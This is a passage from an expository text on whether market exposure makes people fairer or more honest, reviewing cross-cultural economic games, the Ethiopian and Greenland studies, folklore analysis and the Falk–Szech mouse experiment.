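Personal ties help business deals partly by providing information. Norman could vouch for Diana, and Maghribi merchants got warnings by letter about agents they had never met. Where ties serve to spread word of people's reputations, a good enough public record could replace them. The manufacturers Macaulay studied already used credit rating services for this. Records are less useful in unclear cases, such as the 20 missing garments, because someone has to judge whether anyone cheated. Masten and Prüfer argue that members of a trading community are usually better at making such judgments than public officials.

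Social ties also let people punish a cheat outside the market. A congregation, a country club or, in some Ethiopian markets, a clan can make him suffer even if he never needs to trade again. But these groups can punish only their own members. An honest immigrant with no relatives in the diamond trade has no family standing to offer as security, so dealers may refuse him credit.

Affection and loyalty can restrain people who are sure that nobody would notice them cheating, which information and punishment cannot do. A contractor who cares about a manufacturer may not want to steal his fabric even when he could blame the trucker. But people feel this way only about some of their partners. One manufacturer who moved to Asia gave his close contractors nine months to find other work but did not warn the rest.

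## Are people in market societies fairer to strangers?

Most people in a market society buy from, sell to and work for people they hardly know. Such a society constantly needs them to be fair to strangers, even when friendship and shared membership give them no reason to be. If living by trade teaches this fairness, people who buy most of their food should be more generous to an anonymous partner than people who hunt or grow their own. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and more than a dozen colleagues have compared these groups, prompted by a result that Henrich thought might be a mistake.

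### An odd result in Peru

The Machiguenga live in the Amazon forest of south-eastern Peru. Each family hunts, fishes and grows manioc for itself, and people seldom cooperate outside their extended families. In 1995 Henrich was a graduate student in Los Angeles and had just heard about the ultimatum game in a seminar. Ensminger and Henrich recall in *Introduction, Project History, and Guide to the Volume* that Henrich and his teacher, Robert Boyd, both guessed the Machiguenga would play it like everyone else. In most cities where economists had tried the game, players offered their partners 40 to 50 percent of the money on average, and partners often refused offers below 20 percent.

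*Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior* (Henrich 2000) reports that the Machiguenga offered 26 percent on average, and that their most common offer was 15 percent. Ten of the 21 offers were below 20 percent, yet recipients rejected only one of those ten. To check whether his method had caused these results, Henrich repeated the game with graduate students from a single department in Los Angeles. He used the same instructions and a stake of $160, worth about 2.3 days' pay to the students, as the original stake was to the Machiguenga. The students offered 48 percent.

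Afterwards, Machiguenga who had received low offers tended to say it was just bad luck that they had not been the first player. Some of the students admitted they would have offered less than half if they had not feared a refusal. The few Machiguenga who offered half called it fair, although they were sure others would accept less. These few had all dealt with Westerners, especially missionaries, more than their neighbours had, so they may have learned this idea of fairness from religion rather than trade.

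### The first fifteen societies

Henrich and Boyd then recruited anthropologists to run the game in other small societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues published the first results in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) and a full account in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* (2005). Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to 58 percent, a much wider range than among students around the world. No society's members behaved as if they cared only about money.

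To explain the differences, the researchers ranked the societies by how much people traded and by how much their livelihoods depended on cooperation beyond the immediate family. They set the rankings by standing in a line and swapping places until nobody needed to move. Offers were higher in societies that ranked high on either scale, and together the scales accounted for 47 percent of the variation between group averages.

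However, Henrich and colleagues' market scale averaged each society's rank for trade with its ranks for settlement size and political complexity, because the three were closely correlated. The result could therefore reflect living in larger settlements or under chiefs as much as buying and selling.

The cooperation scale suggests that people can learn to share fairly without much trade. Successful Aché hunters in Paraguay often leave their catch outside the camp for others to find, to avoid seeming boastful, and everyone then shares the meat. In the game, 79 percent of the Aché offered 40 or 50 percent. The Hadza of Tanzania also share meat, but with complaints, and a hunter may wait until dark to sneak his catch into his shelter. In the game, the Hadza made low offers and often rejected the low offers they received. These parallels are persuasive, but the researchers drew them after seeing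 how people had played.

### The 2010 study

Ensminger and Henrich regret that the first round had no fixed procedure. For the second, the team wrote one script, had it translated into each local language and back, and made every player pass a comprehension test. Henrich and 13 colleagues published the results in 2010, covering 2,148 people in 15 populations, four of which had also been in the first round. The stake was a day's local wage, which came to $50 in rural Missouri and about $2 in many of the other places.

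They also replaced the ranking with a measurement of market integration. Researchers asked households what they had eaten in the past 24 hours and how much of it they had bought, then calculated the average share of calories bought in each community. The table gives this share and, for each game, the average offer as a percentage of the stake.

| Population | Calories bought | Dictator game | Ultimatum game | Third-party punishment game |
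|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza, Tanzania | 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 1 | 41 | 44 | 33 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 7 | 26 | 27 | 20 |
| Yasawa, Fiji | 21 | 35 | 40 | 27 |
| Shuar, Ecuador | 22 | 35 | 37 | 37 |
| Sursurunga, Papua New Guinea | 24 | 41 | 51 | 37 |
| Gusii, Kenya | 28 | 33 | 40 | 36 |
| Maragoli, Kenya | 43 | 35 | 25 | 34 |
| Dolgan and Nganasan, Siberia | 63 | 37 | 43 | not played |
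| Samburu, Kenya | 69 | 40 | 35 | 31 |
| Isanga, Tanzania | 70 | 36 | 38 | 33 |
| Orma, Kenya | 72 | 42 | not reported | not played |
| Sanquianga, Colombia | 82 | 47 | 48 | 43 |
| Accra, Ghana | 100 | 42 | 44 | 28 |
| Rural Missouri, United States | 100 | 47 | 48 | not played |

Dictator offers ranged from 26 to 47 percent of the stake, and their correlation with market integration was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The researchers then controlled for each player's age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size, religion and community size. People still offered about 2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the stake, depending on the game, where their community bought 20 percentage points more of its food. In the dictator game, the predicted difference between a community that buys none of its food and one that buys all of it is about 17 percentage points.

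Market integration is a poor predictor of what any one person will do. All the predictors together explain only about 10 percent of the variation between individual dictator offers. Among the Hadza, the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual offers spread around their average, was 25 points, more than the gap between the Hadza and Missouri averages. A correlation of 0.72 is compatible with this because it uses village averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals.

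### Religion and the size of the community

Religion was the only other factor consistently associated with higher offers. Across the three games, Christians and Muslims offered about 6 points more than people who followed a local religion or none. The researchers suggest that belief in a powerful god who punishes wrongdoing may have spread together with fairness in large societies. The Hadza, by contrast, recognize a high god who takes no interest in how people behave.

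The finding about religion is less secure than the one about markets. Only 11 percent of the people in the study belonged to no world religion, and most of them lived in Africa. When Henrich and his colleagues allowed for differences between continents, the effect of religion across all three games nearly vanished, while that of market integration grew. But they report that religion still made a difference of about 6 points within Africa.

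People in larger communities were not more generous, but they were more willing to give up money to punish a low offer. In the third-party game, Gusii bystanders, who live in communities of about 4,000 people, on average fined Player 1 for giving less than 41 percent. On Yasawa, where villages have about 100 people, bystanders on average fined Player 1 only for giving less than 4 percent. Henrich and his colleagues think small communities can keep people in line by gossiping about offenders and refusing to help them, so costly punishment is unnecessary and may start a feud. They think large communities need people who are willing to punish because reputations are less reliable there.

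### Why norms might explain the pattern

Most of the norms in a small community govern how people treat kin, friends and those of higher rank. Trade with outsiders needs different norms. Henrich calls these "market norms" in a popular account on Evonomics, and says they require people to pass up chances to help a relative by cheating a stranger. In his view, markets and these norms developed together, and a market collapses into favouritism and corruption if people fall back on older loyalties.

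Individuals then acquire the norms by copying the people around them, especially successful ones. In experiments that Henrich and colleagues cite, children who had watched someone act generously or selfishly copied the behavior, and some still did so months later. American children play these games rather selfishly and become fairer until their early twenties. The 2005 paper argues that people eventually internalize a rule such as treating strangers equitably, meaning that they come to value it as a goal in itself.

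The dictator game matters to this argument because the recipient cannot refuse the offer. In the first round of research, most of the evidence came from the ultimatum game, so people in market societies might only have been better at guessing what their partners would refuse. But market integration made more difference in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game, the opposite of what we would expect if that were the whole explanation. With community size held constant, people in more market-integrated societies were also more willing to accept low offers in the ultimatum game, so those making offers there did not face harsher partners.

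The third-party game also counts against fear of punishment as the explanation. Players offered less on average than in the dictator game, even though a bystander could fine them. In Accra, the average offer was 28 percent, compared with 42 percent in the dictator game. Different people played the two games, but it is hard to see how fear of punishment could have lowered offers.

This is good evidence that people act on more than prudence, but it does not show whether they follow an internalized norm or a habit, because a day's wage may be too little to make them break a habit. In the ultimatum game, raising the stake to as much as three months' income barely changes what people offer, but a refusal then also costs the first player more, so even a selfish player has reason to avoid a low offer.

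Low offers do not necessarily show a lack of morals. Henrich points out on Evonomics that people who keep the money may be putting their family and friends before a stranger. A Machiguenga father who keeps 85 percent of the stake may be doing what his neighbours consider right.

The unknown person was also not quite a stranger. Players knew from the script that their partner came from the same village, or in Accra from the same workplace. A Hadza camp has about 30 people, so a player there must have known everyone who might receive the money. Even the Missouri town was small enough for nearly all the families to know each other. The study therefore measures how people treat a neighbour when they don't know which neighbour it is. This may bring out the norms they use with strangers, but nobody had to share with an outsider, so the results are not direct evidence of moral universalism.

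### Fifteen averages and two exceptions

With so few populations, one or two can change the result. Without the Hadza and the Tsimane, the two populations with the lowest dictator offers, the correlation drops to a little under 0.6, using the rounded averages in the table. The Tsimane games also had procedural problems. One group heard the instructions late in the day and went home before playing, and another played straight after church. Without the Tsimane, the link between market integration and ultimatum offers is no longer statistically significant, though the researchers argue that the procedural problems probably raised Tsimane offers.

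The dictator game result is more robust. Henrich and his colleagues recalculated it on the cautious assumption that only populations, not the individuals in them, count as independent cases, and they allowed for differences between continents. A market integration score 20 points higher was then associated with offers about 4 points higher, and the result remained highly significant.

The two populations from Papua New Guinea do not fit the pattern. The Au buy 1 percent of their calories and live five hours' walk from the nearest market, yet they gave 41 percent in the dictator game, almost as much as people in Accra. In the first round, they had made ultimatum game offers of more than half, which their partners often refused. Among the Au, a large gift puts the receiver in debt to the giver, who may demand repayment at an awkward time. People therefore give generously to gain influence and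 refuse gifts to avoid the debt.

Henrich's team added the Sursurunga, who live far from the Au but have similar customs, to see whether the exception would recur, and it did. Without these two populations, the correlation rises to about 0.9. But discarding them for that reason would be wrong, because they show that a high offer can mean something quite different from fairness. Dictator offers elsewhere may also reflect some local custom about gifts.

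### Did players believe that nobody was watching?

Some critics think that players give money away because they don't fully believe they are anonymous. Henrich and his colleagues reply that people in small groups, where secrets are hard to keep, ought to doubt their anonymity most and therefore give most, but except in New Guinea, they generally gave least.

The players knew, however, that the researcher would see their decisions. To test whether this mattered, members of the team had people in four populations play dictator games in which even the researcher could not tell who had given what. The added anonymity made no measurable difference among the Orma and Samburu in Kenya. It lowered offers in Missouri, though by less than it usually does among American students, and had some effect among the Sanquianga in Colombia.

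Missouri and the Sanquianga had the highest dictator offers in the study, so concern for the researcher's opinion may have exaggerated the upper end of the pattern. The researchers suggest that players care less about what foreigners think of them, which would explain why the Kenyan results did not change when players were anonymous. The two Kenyan groups, the Orma and the Samburu, buy about 70 percent of their food and gave 40 percent or more in the ordinary game. Their generosity when nobody could identify them is the project's best evidence that people in a market-integrated society will share without an audience. However, all four populations tested this way buy most of their food, so there is no such check for the societies that buy the least.

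Henrich and his colleagues also think that students find the dictator game ambiguous, look for clues about which norm applies, and may take elaborate secrecy as a hint that they are free to be selfish. This is plausible, but it weakens the game as a measure of character. If players are working out what the situation calls for, an even split may show that they recognize a sharing task, and they might still keep the extra money when a customer overpays.

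### Fair traders or fair communities?

Smith expected a dealer who makes many contracts to be more reliable than someone who makes few. Henrich's team found little evidence of this difference between people in the same community. In the first round, people who worked for wages made no higher ultimatum offers than their neighbours in six of the societies the researchers checked. The Orma were the one clear exception. For *Economic Games Among the Amazonian Tsimane*, Gurven (2004) ran the games in five Tsimane villages at different distances from the only market town. According to Henrich and colleagues, distance was unrelated to how people played. Which village they came from did matter, for reasons nobody identified.

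The 2010 study had figures for how much food individual households bought in some places. It split each figure into the community average and the household's difference from that average. Only the community average predicted generosity, and households that bought more food than their neighbours were no more generous.

They had expected this because they think a whole community shares its norms, so a woman who grows her own vegetables in a trading town learns the same rules as the shopkeeper next door. They also point out that a household's purchases over a day or two are a noisy measure of how it lives. Both points are reasonable. But if they are right about norms, people are civilized by growing up in a place where many people trade, whether or not they trade themselves.

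The cause is hard to identify because communities that buy their food differ from the others in many ways. Henrich and his colleagues expect their measure to reflect the strength of the rule of law as well, which they did not measure separately. Where police and courts make it safe to deal with strangers, people may buy more food and share more with an unknown neighbour, even if buying food does not make them fairer.

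## Is it the market that makes people more cooperative?

Communities that buy more of their food tend to share more with an unknown neighbour, but this pattern does not show that markets make people fair. People who already trust strangers may find it easier to start a market. A third factor, such as good courts or a new religion, might also encourage both trade and fairness. Ideally, researchers would set up markets in randomly chosen villages and compare how fairly people behave there and in other villages a generation later. Nobody has done that, so economists look for people whose exposure to trade differs for reasons unrelated to their morals.

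### Markets that began as army camps

The Arsi Oromo are herders in the highlands south of Addis Ababa. They had no towns or trading centres when Menelik, who became emperor of Ethiopia in 1889, conquered them. He held the area with military camps, which he placed on easily defended high ground away from the trade routes. Hundreds of soldiers came with their families, and people began to trade at the camps. After Menelik died in 1913, the camps lost their military purpose and became marketplaces.

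In *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* (2024, revised 2025), the economist Devesh Rustagi uses this accident of history as a natural experiment. He compares people who belong to the same clan and attend the same market but live at different distances from it. His sample covers 52 small groups of households around three markets. The households have no paved roads or transport, and the walk to market takes between one and five hours. People who live closer go more often.

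This design makes several rival explanations less likely. Honest people are unlikely to have moved closer to the markets, because the settlements are older than the markets and the Arsi believe that living on ancestral land brings spiritual protection. Elders reported that hardly any household heads had moved away in sixty years. Better law near the markets probably isn't the cause either, since people there don't consider going to the police when a livestock deal goes wrong.

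Rustagi measured cooperation partly with a game for two anonymous players, who each receive six one-birr notes. Each player can put any of them into a common pot, which the experimenter increases by half and divides equally. A player who contributes one birr gets 0.75 back, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But if both contribute everything, each ends with nine birr instead of six.

A player might contribute little because he is selfish or because he expects his partner to be. To separate these motives, Rustagi also asked players how much they would give for each amount their partner might give, from zero to six. He used the answers to measure "conditional cooperation", the willingness to cooperate if others do. A player scores 1 if he gives more whenever his partner gives more, and 0 if he never gives anything.

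His other measures concern the forest each group manages in common. Members take turns patrolling it against outsiders, which takes up the patroller's time but benefits everyone. Some groups also ban grazing for part of the year to protect young trees.

| Measure | Average | Change with each extra 1.1 hours' walk to market |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation score | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Players who clearly cooperate if their partner does | 47% | −13 points |
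| Contribution without knowing the partner's | 2.1 birr | −0.6 birr |
| Contribution expected from the partner | 2.7 birr | −0.65 birr |
| Time spent on forest patrol each month | 28 hours | −6 hours |
| Length of the yearly grazing ban | 1.5 months | −0.8 months |
| People reporting a grazing rule | 45% | −19 points |

These differences are large, and all seven are statistically significant at the 1 percent level. However, four come from the same game and two from the same grazing rules, so they are not all independent evidence. Groups near a market town may also patrol more because more outsiders come to take their wood, rather than because they are more cooperative. The game does not have this problem, so its results are more convincing.

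Nearly all the measures concern cooperation with neighbours. The patrols and grazing rules protect a forest that the players' own group uses, and the anonymous partner belonged to the same group, though they could be from another clan or hamlet. The study therefore provides little evidence about moral universalism. It is evidence against the fear that markets weaken local communities, since people who lived near a market did more for their own group than people who lived far from one did for theirs.

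### Livestock and rubber boots

Rustagi thinks the effect comes from trade in goods that make cheating easy. The Arsi mostly trade livestock, and a buyer cannot easily tell whether a cow is ill or how much milk it gives. To find out how people deal with this problem, he told 8 to 10 people in each group a story in which a man named Ibsaa sells cows to a man named Barentu. The cows die some months later, and Barentu suspects that Ibsaa knew they were sick.

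People who lived far from a market said they usually traded with people they knew and met at weddings and funerals. If Ibsaa cheated, the news would spread, and people would shut him out of future deals, weddings and funerals. People near a market mostly bought from strangers. Some laughed when Rustagi asked whether Barentu should find Ibsaa and get his money back. The market at Dodola draws about 5,000 people, who have no fixed places and only four hours to trade, so a buyer may never see the same seller again.

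Rustagi also asked whether market exchange teaches people not to cheat. Those near markets generally agreed and spoke of *amanuu*, or trust. Groups were 40 percentage points less likely to agree for each additional 1.1 hours' walk from a market. These answers show what people believe about themselves, and people who depend on a market have reason to speak well of it. Rustagi did not measure how often sellers at Dodola actually pass off sick animals as healthy.

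Two further tests compare livestock with goods that buyers can inspect. In one, Rustagi looked at three other nearby markets that mainly sell goods such as metal pots, polyester cloth and rubber boots, which buyers can check for dents or cracks. If contact with outsiders or greater prosperity made people cooperative, living near these markets should also make them more cooperative. But distance from the markets made no significant difference to conditional cooperation. People who lived farther away patrolled more and had longer grazing bans, which neither explanation predicts.

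The other test compares the two days a week that the livestock markets run, with animals sold on the first day and mostly other goods on the second. People who came more often on the first day were more cooperative in the game and spent more time on patrol, but visits on the second day were not associated with either. Grazing rules, however, were about as common among people who came often on the second day as among those who came often on the first. This test is weaker than the comparison of distances, since people choose which days they go to market. Rustagi accepts that neither test is conclusive.

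### Punishing the clan

A buyer at Dodola who has lost track of a dishonest seller can still punish the seller's clan. When two Arsi strangers meet, they ask each other's clan before each other's name. People near the markets told Rustagi that a cheated buyer should tell everyone the seller's clan, so that others can refuse to trade with it. If the seller is not Oromo, people refuse to deal with his ethnic group, which they identify by appearance, language or accent.

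Other members of the clan then have a reason to deter potential cheats. This resembles the arrangement among New York diamond dealers, except that here the victim can't identify the individual cheat and punishes innocent people instead. A seller could also lie about which clan he belongs to. Rustagi replies that the custom would have died out if such lying were common. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

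Trade at these markets is only partly anonymous. Buyers usually know nothing about a seller's past, but they know which group will suffer if he cheats. Sellers may be honest partly because they fear what their relatives would say. Rustagi's interviews cannot show how much this fear matters, because people near markets relied on both civic values and clan punishment.

### Private dice rolls in Greenland

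In Greenland, researchers can compare people who live in the same village but depend on markets to different degrees. Some hunt and fish for much of their food and share large catches according to local custom, while their neighbours work in shops, schools or fish factories and buy what they eat. In *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023) tested the honesty of 543 people in 13 towns and settlements. The details below come from an earlier version, a chapter in Agneman's *Essays on the Political Economy of Development* (2020).

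Each participant rolled a die in private and reported the number. A one paid 10 Danish kroner (about $1.50), a two paid 20, and so on up to 60. As with the bankers' coin tosses, only a group's average could reveal lying. Honest reports should earn about 35 kroner on average.

Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco varied who would lose from a lie. Some participants were not told where the money they did not claim would go. Others learned that it would go to another person taking the survey, which they knew covered the whole country, and a third group that it would go to someone from their own town or settlement. The table shows approximate average claims in kroner, calculated from the results in the 2020 version.

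| Participants | No co-villager mentioned | A co-villager would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Half or more of their food from hunting, fishing, gathering or sharing | 41 | 34 |
| Most of their food from the market | 37 | 36 |
| Work in hunting, fishing or boating | 45 | 34 |
| Work in other sectors | 37 | 36 |

Hunters and fishers were honest when a lie would cost a fellow villager money, but overclaimed when it would not. People who made their living from the market claimed about the same amount no matter who would lose money. The hunters and fishers therefore had moral standards, but applied them to fewer people.

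This result bears directly on character, because nobody could catch a liar. It also differs from the 2010 finding by Henrich's team that households that bought more food than their neighbours were no more generous. The Greenland study measured lying rather than giving, and it classified people by how they usually lived rather than by what they had bought in the past day or two. Either difference might explain why it found a contrast within villages.

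But people in Greenland choose how to live, and those who are comfortable with outsiders may prefer jobs that involve dealing with them. To reduce this problem, Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco looked only at people who still lived in the village where they were born. The pattern was about as strong and remained statistically significant for occupation, but not for diet, because the sample was so much smaller. They then used the size of people's birthplaces and where their parents were born to predict who would live traditionally. These estimates pointed in the same direction but were too imprecise to be conclusive.

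The traditional participants also had less education, lower incomes and closer kinship networks, were more religious, and spent less time online. The contrast between the groups largely held after allowing for these differences, so they do not seem to explain it. Religion is also an unlikely source of the honesty towards strangers, since the more religious group lied more when no co-villager would lose out.

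The hunters claimed almost as much when another survey participant would lose the money (38.7 kroner) as they did in the first version of the game (39 kroner), when the money came from a research project. The universities of Copenhagen and Greenland supported that project, and Greenland is a former Danish colony. Someone might feel freer to take money from a project with Danish backing than from a stranger in the next town, but since the claims were so similar, resentment of the researchers can hardly explain all the cheating.

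### How do researchers measure moral universalism?

Economists describe the contrast in Greenland as one between moral universalism and particularism. A particularist thinks people owe more to those close to them. In *Moral Boundaries*, Enke (2023) gives the example of a man who ran a German soup kitchen as a volunteer for 12 years. In 2018 he announced that it would stop serving Syrian refugees and put Germans first. He was plainly not selfish, but he thought he should help only some people.

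In Enke's account, universalism measures how quickly a person's concern for others falls as they become more distant, not the total amount of concern. A universalist is therefore not necessarily a better person, since someone who treats her brother and a stranger equally might be generous to both or cold to both.

A common survey asks people to divide $100 between two others, for example a friend and a stranger. They cannot keep any of it, so greed doesn't affect the split. Someone who gives each person $50 counts as fully universalist. Other researchers compare how much people trust family and strangers, or check whether people donate to local or distant causes. These measures tend to give similar results.

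Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026), in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, criticize the $100 question as Enke and two colleagues used it in 2022. That survey told respondents to assume that all the recipients had the same income, so that nobody would favour the poorer one. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne think this instruction fails for four reasons:

- Fifty dollars buys more in Ethiopia than in the United States, so someone who wants to help both people equally may give the American more.
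- Respondents who have to imagine a foreigner with an American income may think of a Canadian rather than a Ugandan.
- People with equal incomes can have very unequal wealth.
- An income of $20,000 is low in the United States but very high in Uganda, and respondents may favour the person who ranks lower at home.

The fifth objection is that some groups overlap. If a Christian divides money between a fellow Christian and a random American, the "stranger" is probably Christian too, since about 70 percent of Americans are. An equal split therefore shows little about how the respondent treats outsiders.

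These objections are reasonable, and the proposed remedy is simply to ask about people with the same standard of living and similar social standing, and to choose the stranger from outside the group. But Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne did not repeat the survey with the new wording, so nobody knows how much the old wording distorted the answers.

Most of the critique does not affect the evidence on markets, because neither the Greenland study nor Enke's study of folklore used the $100 question. But the point about overlapping groups applies to Greenland, where "another person taking the survey" might have lived in the participant's own village. If some hunters thought of that and held back, the true gap between how they treat strangers and neighbours is larger than the table shows.

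### Folktales from 943 societies

In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke (2023) used the traditional stories of 943 pre-industrial societies to test whether the pattern holds beyond Ethiopia and Greenland. The folklorist Yuri Berezkin had catalogued 2,564 motifs, which are short summaries of a story, image or lesson, and recorded which societies told each one. The economists Michalopoulos and Xue had then used software to identify the concepts in each motif, counting a concept as present if the motif contained the word itself or any of the 50 terms most closely related to it.

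Enke turned these records into measures. His market index is the share of 30 concepts, such as "trade", "money" and "profit", that appear anywhere in a society's folklore. He built four moral measures in a similar way:

- Prosociality compares words such as "sharing" and "helping" with words for selfishness.
- Trust counts concepts related to trusting other people.
- Universalism compares words such as "justice", "fairness" and "tolerance" with words such as "family", "homeland" and "obedience".
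- Moral emotions cover guilt, shame and anger.

Societies with more market concepts in their stories scored higher on all four measures. A one-standard-deviation increase in the market index went with an increase of 0.29 standard deviations in prosociality, 0.41 in trust, 0.40 in universalism and 0.44 in moral emotions. These figures are adjusted for continent and for the number of motifs catalogued for each society, since a society with more recorded stories will mention more of everything.

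This method ignores context, so a tale that praises a generous man and a tale that mocks him both count as mentions of generosity. It may also be a problem that the market and moral measures come from the same stories. A story about a merchant is likely to involve trust or cheating, since these make trade interesting to hear about. Storytellers in a trading society might therefore talk more about honesty even if people there were no more honest.

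Enke checked his market index against anthropologists' records of trade and money in a smaller set of societies, and the two agreed. He had no such direct check for the moral measures. He found that they are higher in societies that believe in a moralizing god, but this is only indirect support. He also found similar results with just two words for each measure, so his choice of words probably does not explain the pattern.

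Even if folklore does reflect morals, distant societies differ in too many ways for a simple comparison to isolate the effect of trade. Enke therefore compared pairs of societies less than 100 kilometres apart, which tend to have a similar climate and history, and still found strong links between the market index and all four moral measures. By contrast, societies whose stories more often mentioned schools and teachers scored lower on universalism, which counts against the idea that the market index merely measures modernization.

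This still leaves open whether trade changed morals or the reverse. To address this, Enke uses only the differences in market activity that geography predicts, based on how close a society lived to ancient trade routes and how ecologically diverse its surroundings were. People who live where different environments meet have more to gain from trade because their neighbours produce different things. If geography influences morals only by encouraging trade, any link between geography and morals must come from trade.

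With this method, the estimate for universalism rises from 0.40 to 1.32. Some increase is expected, because rough measurements like word counts tend to make a real relationship look weaker than it is. But the increase might also mean that trade routes changed morals in other ways. Merchants carried religions as well as goods, and Enke took his trade routes from a study of how trade spread Islam. People might have learned ideas of universal justice from a new religion rather than from buying and selling. Ecological diversity is less open to this objection, and Enke reports very similar results when he uses it alone. The estimate for trust is the least secure, because it loses statistical significance when he compares only societies within the same modern country.

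Enke called this causal evidence tentative in 2023, but wrote more confidently in a magazine article, *Reconnecting Morality with Political Economy* (2025), that the more people deal with strangers in markets, the more they develop norms of impersonal trust. The earlier wording fits the evidence better.

### Experiments that assign people to markets

A randomized experiment avoids these problems, because chance decides who takes part in a market. In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, Margalit and Shayo gave people from a national sample in England substantial sums to invest over six weeks. According to an earlier version of the paper (Margalit and Shayo 2017), 62 percent of the participants had never invested in stocks. Investing in stocks moved people to the right on economic questions. For example, they put more weight on merit and personal responsibility and became more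 favourable to privatizing national insurance.

This is good evidence that even brief experience of a market can change what people think. But Margalit and Shayo measured political and economic opinions, and someone who comes to believe that the rich deserve their money may be no more or less honest than before. Buying shares also involves no customers to cheat or promises to keep, so it gives investors little practice in the conduct that the doux commerce thesis is about.

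A similar trial in Israel came closer to the thesis. In *Financial market exposure increases generalized trust*, Jha, Shayo and Weiss encouraged people to hold or trade stocks for up to seven weeks. According to Stanford's summary, the share who said that most people can be trusted rose by about 6 percentage points, a quarter of the control group's level. The change seems to have come mainly from people with strong political loyalties. Greater trust in others doesn't show that people became more trustworthy, and dishonest traders can exploit it.

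In *Markets and morality*, Chen and Reinhart (2025) randomly assigned workers in several countries to different market conditions, including one in which they competed for pay in a tournament. In poorer countries, workers who competed became more committed to moral rules, especially towards outsiders. The more productive of them also gave more to charity, while the less productive gave less. In richer countries, workers who competed became less committed to moral rules, and the effects on donations and on attitudes to outsiders were not significant. So the same kind of market experience may have opposite effects in different places, though a pay tournament is a contest between workers rather than trade between a buyer and a seller.

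The most direct test would be to give villagers access to an ordinary market. *Markets and the Making of ‘Modern’ Sensibilities* (Jaravel, Ngoma and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for such a test in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where a local charity offers people in randomly chosen villages a weekly motorbike taxi to the largest market in the city of Kananga. Unlike the investors in England and Israel, these villagers would meet the people they traded with.

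### Which mechanisms fit the evidence?

Fear for one's own reputation cannot explain how people behaved in the private dice rolls in Greenland or the anonymous game in Ethiopia, because nobody could connect a player with what he did. In Ethiopia, personal reputation mattered most far from the markets, where people traded with acquaintances. Nearer the markets, clan punishment partly took its place. But players did not know their partner's clan, so clan punishment cannot directly explain why people near markets cooperated more. They seem to have brought a habit or an internalized norm to the game.

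It is harder to tell which of the two it was, because the stakes were again small. A liar in Greenland could gain at most about $7.50, and a player in Ethiopia earned about a day's wage on average. Enke's finding on guilt and shame supports the internalized norms explanation, since those feelings enforce a rule when nobody is watching, but it is based on how often words for those feelings appear in stories.

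The studies also differ on how people acquire these norms. In Ethiopia, distance from a market had about as large an effect on the young as on the old, although older people had been going to market for longer. Rustagi takes this as indirect evidence that parents pass the norms on. If so, someone who grew up near a market may be more cooperative without having traded much. The Greenland results suggest a larger role for a person's own way of life, because people in the same village behaved differently. Part of that difference could still come from parents, if hunters' children tend to become hunters, or from people with different norms choosing different work.

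If Rustagi is right about livestock, markets promote honesty most where buyers most need it. The economic theory of reputation predicts nearly the opposite, since a seller whom customers cannot catch has little to lose by cheating. Both can be right if the fear of losing customers does little to deter cheating in such markets and communities develop norms of honesty to make up for it. Communities that don't develop such norms may lose the trade, as in Akerlof's market for used cars, and a study of thriving markets would not include them.

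## Does competing in a market make people behave worse?

The best-known laboratory experiment on markets and morals, in which chance decided who traded, suggested that markets make people behave worse.

### The price of a mouse

In 2012 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered volunteers in Bonn money to let a laboratory mouse die, and published the results as *Morals and Markets* (2013). The instructions, quoted in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013), told each volunteer that a young, healthy mouse was in their care and could expect to live about two years. The volunteers also watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. Their choices decided whether real mice lived. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, and the researchers bought and looked after the ones that volunteers saved.

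Some volunteers decided alone whether to take 10 euros and let the mouse die, and 46.0 percent took the money. Others bargained in pairs, a buyer and a seller, over how to divide 20 euros. If they agreed, the mouse died. Otherwise it lived and neither received anything. Over ten rounds, 72.2 percent of the sellers accepted 10 euros or less at least once. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, 75.9 percent did, and sellers' prices fell to about 5 euros. The market made much less difference when people traded shop vouchers instead of mice, so the results for mice were not simply due to a general willingness to settle for less in a market.

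Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) lists the explanations that Falk and Szech suggested: two traders can share the blame, seeing others trade makes it look acceptable, and haggling draws attention away from the mouse. It also objects to the conclusion that markets "erode" morals, because the word implies a lasting change, which the experiment did not test for. The news release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), goes further than the experiment and connects the result with child labour and the search for the cheapest electronics.

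Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argue that Falk and Szech labeled their market and non-market conditions the wrong way round. Most shoppers never haggle. They see a price and decide whether to pay it, as when someone chooses between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate. The volunteers who decided alone were in that position, so on this reading the market was the more moral setting. This describes supermarkets fairly, but people do haggle over used cars and supply contracts, and the doux commerce thesis began with merchants who bargained for a living.

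Breyer and Weimann also found that 45.9 percent of the mice died when volunteers decided alone and 47.7 percent died when they bargained in pairs. Falk and Szech had argued that only about 21 percent should have died in the paired version (45.9 percent of 45.9 percent), because both partners had to be willing. That calculation is wrong because partners can split the money unevenly. If one would settle for 4 euros and the other wants 15, they can still make a deal, although the second would have refused 10 euros alone. But the nearly equal death rates don't show that people were equally reluctant in both versions, because either of two bargainers could save the mouse by refusing, while only one person could when volunteers decided alone.

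Their third objection has proved the most important. The two versions differed in several ways at once. For example, people who decided alone made a single choice, which counted, while pairs played ten rounds, of which only one, chosen at random, counted.

### One round or ten?

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020; journal version 2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, tested the effect of the market separately from the effect of repetition. They offered students in Zurich up to 20 Swiss francs. If a student took the money, the researchers cancelled a donation of 60 francs, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In a separate group, 61 of 62 students expected most people to call taking the money inappropriate.

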